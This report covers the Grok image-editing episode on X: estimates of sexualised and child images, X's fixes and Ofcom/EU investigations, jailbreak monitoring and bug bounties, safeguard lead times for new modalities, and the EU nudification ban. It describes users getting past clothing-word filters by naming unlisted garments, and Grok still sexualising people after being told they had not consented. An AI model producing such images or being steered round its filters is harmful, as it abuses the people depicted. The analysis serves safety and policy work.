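Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably showed women in a sexualised way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions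 of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total.

With a sample that large, chance accounts for less than one percentage point either way. The estimates probably differ because the teams counted different things. The Center included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither team could check whether the people shown had agreed to the pictures.

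The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Chance affects this estimate more. The sample is consistent with anything from about 19,000 to 28,000 images, and even the low end is appalling for eleven days of a new feature. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is somewhat overstated, because 23,000 is an estimate, not a minimum, and some images the Center called sexualised may fall outside the legal definition.

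### What X changed and what regulators did

The main dates come from Holyrood, from Ofcom (2026), the British regulator for online safety, and from the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | The image feature launches on X |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X and asks for an explanation by 9 January |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits image generation by Grok's account to paying users |
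| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X says Grok will no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing |
| 3 February | Ofcom decides that xAI itself is outside its jurisdiction in this case |
| 17 February | Ofcom announces an audit of X and Grok using its own test accounts |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows the investigation to illegal content and how X handles complaints about it |

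Limiting the feature to paying users greatly reduced the number of images. But it didn't distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones, and the restriction that did came 16 days after launch. Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day before X limited access. At that rate, if a patch took ten days, Grok would post about 2 million more in the meantime.

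The January fix also had gaps. The new limits applied to Grok's account on X, but its separate app and website kept generating sexual content in private. Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users can get around a rule about types of clothing by asking for a garment that isn't on the list. A check that compared the finished picture with the uploaded photo could detect whether the person was now wearing less, however the request was worded.

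Stopping new images did not remove the old ones, and on 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly accessible. In October, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cited a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images after users said the people shown had not consented.

AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported in January that several countries had banned Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first. Ofcom's investigation is still open. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator will issue a provisional notice if it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, and X can then respond. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever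 is greater. The European Commission is also investigating. The worst of the abuse happened in less than two weeks, but neither investigation had produced a final decision by early December.

X and its critics disagree about who was responsible. X first warned that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same treatment as people who upload it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Later in January, the company said it had zero tolerance for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Vergnolle argues that xAI chose not to give Grok safeguards because it valued speed and provocation more. She cites a press report, based on internal documents, that for most of 2025 only two or three people worked on preventing major harms.

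Her claim about motive is an inference, and X and xAI did not respond to questions from Conger and colleagues. But punishing users can't be the main safeguard for a feature like this, because it happens only after the picture exists. The request was also easy to foresee, since a team that spent an afternoon trying to misuse a photo editor would surely have asked it to undress someone.

### Monitoring, bug bounties and patches

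Even after a careful launch, developers need people and tools to find attacks that earlier tests missed. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes how the company looks for such attacks involving biological and other weapons. It reviews stored conversations and pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks and stolen access keys, especially keys from organisations that Anthropic has exempted from its filters.

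A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, paying more for methods that worked on more questions and got better answers. If a skilled tester needs 50 hours to find one, the top reward is $520 an hour. The company said it would look for signs that jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere, since an attacker who can sell a jailbreak for more has little reason to report it.

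Anthropic expected to fix many weaknesses in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. Attacks that expose a basic flaw could require a new kind of defence, which it expected to take weeks to months. In its tests, creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, but deploying it could take days.

On this basis, Anthropic predicted before launch that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about four to eight days of a six-week weapons project. The forecast relies on Anthropic noticing each jailbreak quickly.

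The faster estimate probably doesn't apply to a modality that the classifiers cannot read. If the attack is a hand-drawn diagram and the filter accepts only text, retraining the filter won't help. The team has to build or buy a multimodal classifier, which takes weeks to months. In the meantime it needs a same-day measure, such as switching off image uploads or sending every image to a slower check.

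Before launch, a team should decide what evidence would show that the risk is within the range it accepts, as the policy in force at Anthropic in 2025 called for. For an image tool, the team might agree to stop widening access if reviewers find more than a set number of violating pictures in a weekly sample. It also has to decide what happens when a classifier fails. Anthropic regards a period when its output classifiers are down and the model still answers harmful requests as worse than a period with a public jailbreak. Returning an error whenever the classifier doesn't respond prevents harmful answers during an outage, but users lose some service.

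Before release, Anthropic compared its new classifiers with an earlier version that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. On a set of successful jailbreaks from outside testers, the earlier version blocked 93.1 percent and the new one 98.3 percent. A team can run the same test on every update, with recordings and pictures included, to check that a patch for one medium doesn't weaken the safeguards for another.

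### How much lead time a new modality needs

| New ability | Start of outside testing | Release to users | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V: understanding images | March 2023 | September 2023 | About 6 months |
| GPT-4o: voice | Early March 2024 | Small group in July, most paying users in September 2024 | Almost 5 months, then more than 6 |
| GPT-4o: generating images | By June 2024 | March 2025 | At least 9 months |

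These cases suggest allowing about six months between the first outside test and a general release. For GPT-4o's voice mode, testing successive versions took nearly four of those months and the small release took about two. Work on the safeguards has to start even earlier, because testers in the second phase already needed safeguards to attack.

The evidence is limited because all three cases come from one company and two involve the same model. The company spent some of the time before release on servers and product design, and the long wait for image generation may have had little to do with safety. Developers can also work faster now, since AI writes much of their code and training data. AI is less useful for finding out how people misuse a product, or for getting experts to judge whether a diagram is dangerous.

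The time estimate for safeguards should depend on the kind of harm. A team can probably finish in weeks if the new medium mostly carries words that the team can convert to text. Harm that exists only in the picture or sound takes longer to address, because it needs its own policy, examples and classifier. Google went six months without offering generated pictures of people, which suggests that skipping this work may only postpone it until after launch.

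### The EU ban on nudification tools

Developers in the EU can no longer decide freely when safeguards against sexualised images are good enough. On 2 December 2026, a ban took effect on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers video and sound as well as pictures. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies.

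The ban applies to general image tools as well as apps built for undressing people. A provider breaks it if the system's purpose is to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification. A person or business using the system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material.

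The law's introductory reasoning, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives examples of adequate safeguards, such as cleaning training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage limits, abuse detection and a way for people to report material. A provider need not use every one, but its safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A developer that moved its text filters to an image editor and never checked the finished pictures would probably struggle to show that it meets this standard, because other companies already check theirs.

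Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that people report, including ways around the safeguards. A provider can legally fix an unexpected jailbreak after launch, but it can't launch without adequate protection against an obvious one.

In April, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when somebody else jailbreaks their system. The final text partly adopts this position, and which corrections it treats as reasonable depends partly on whether the provider has released the model openly. Another digital rights group, EDRi, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure for it.

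The ban would not have covered many of Grok's bikini and underwear pictures in the January estimates, however distressing they were for the people in them. For adults, it applies only to realistic depictions of sexual activity or of intimate parts, which include exposed buttocks and female breasts. A developer that wants to prevent abuse with less explicit pictures as well needs a stricter policy than the law requires.

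Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers don't yet know exactly how it will judge their safeguards.

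The provider of any model that starts to produce sound, images or video has a separate duty to mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. The grace period for systems on the EU market before August 2026 also ended on 2 December.

### When a new modality requires a new risk assessment

The most direct rule is in Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires a service on which users share content to update its risk assessment before making a significant change. Ofcom is examining whether X met this duty. Adding an image editor that posts its results publicly seems a clear example of such a change, but Ofcom has not yet ruled.

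The duty depends on where a model appears. Pictures that users share on a social network count as user content, even if AI made them. According to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. So the same image model may need a formal assessment in one product but not in another.

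In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year and before they introduce functions likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough related that X had to include it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a built-in AI model out of their assessments.

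In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to update their risk assessment when they have reason to think that a change in the model or its use has undermined their earlier conclusions. A new modality would seem to meet that test if it gives users a materially new ability, as when ChatGPT Images 2.0 turned out to draw biological infographics that might help a novice. An improvement in reading neatly printed screenshots might not. The AI Act also lists a model's input and output modalities among the criteria for deciding whether it poses a systemic risk.
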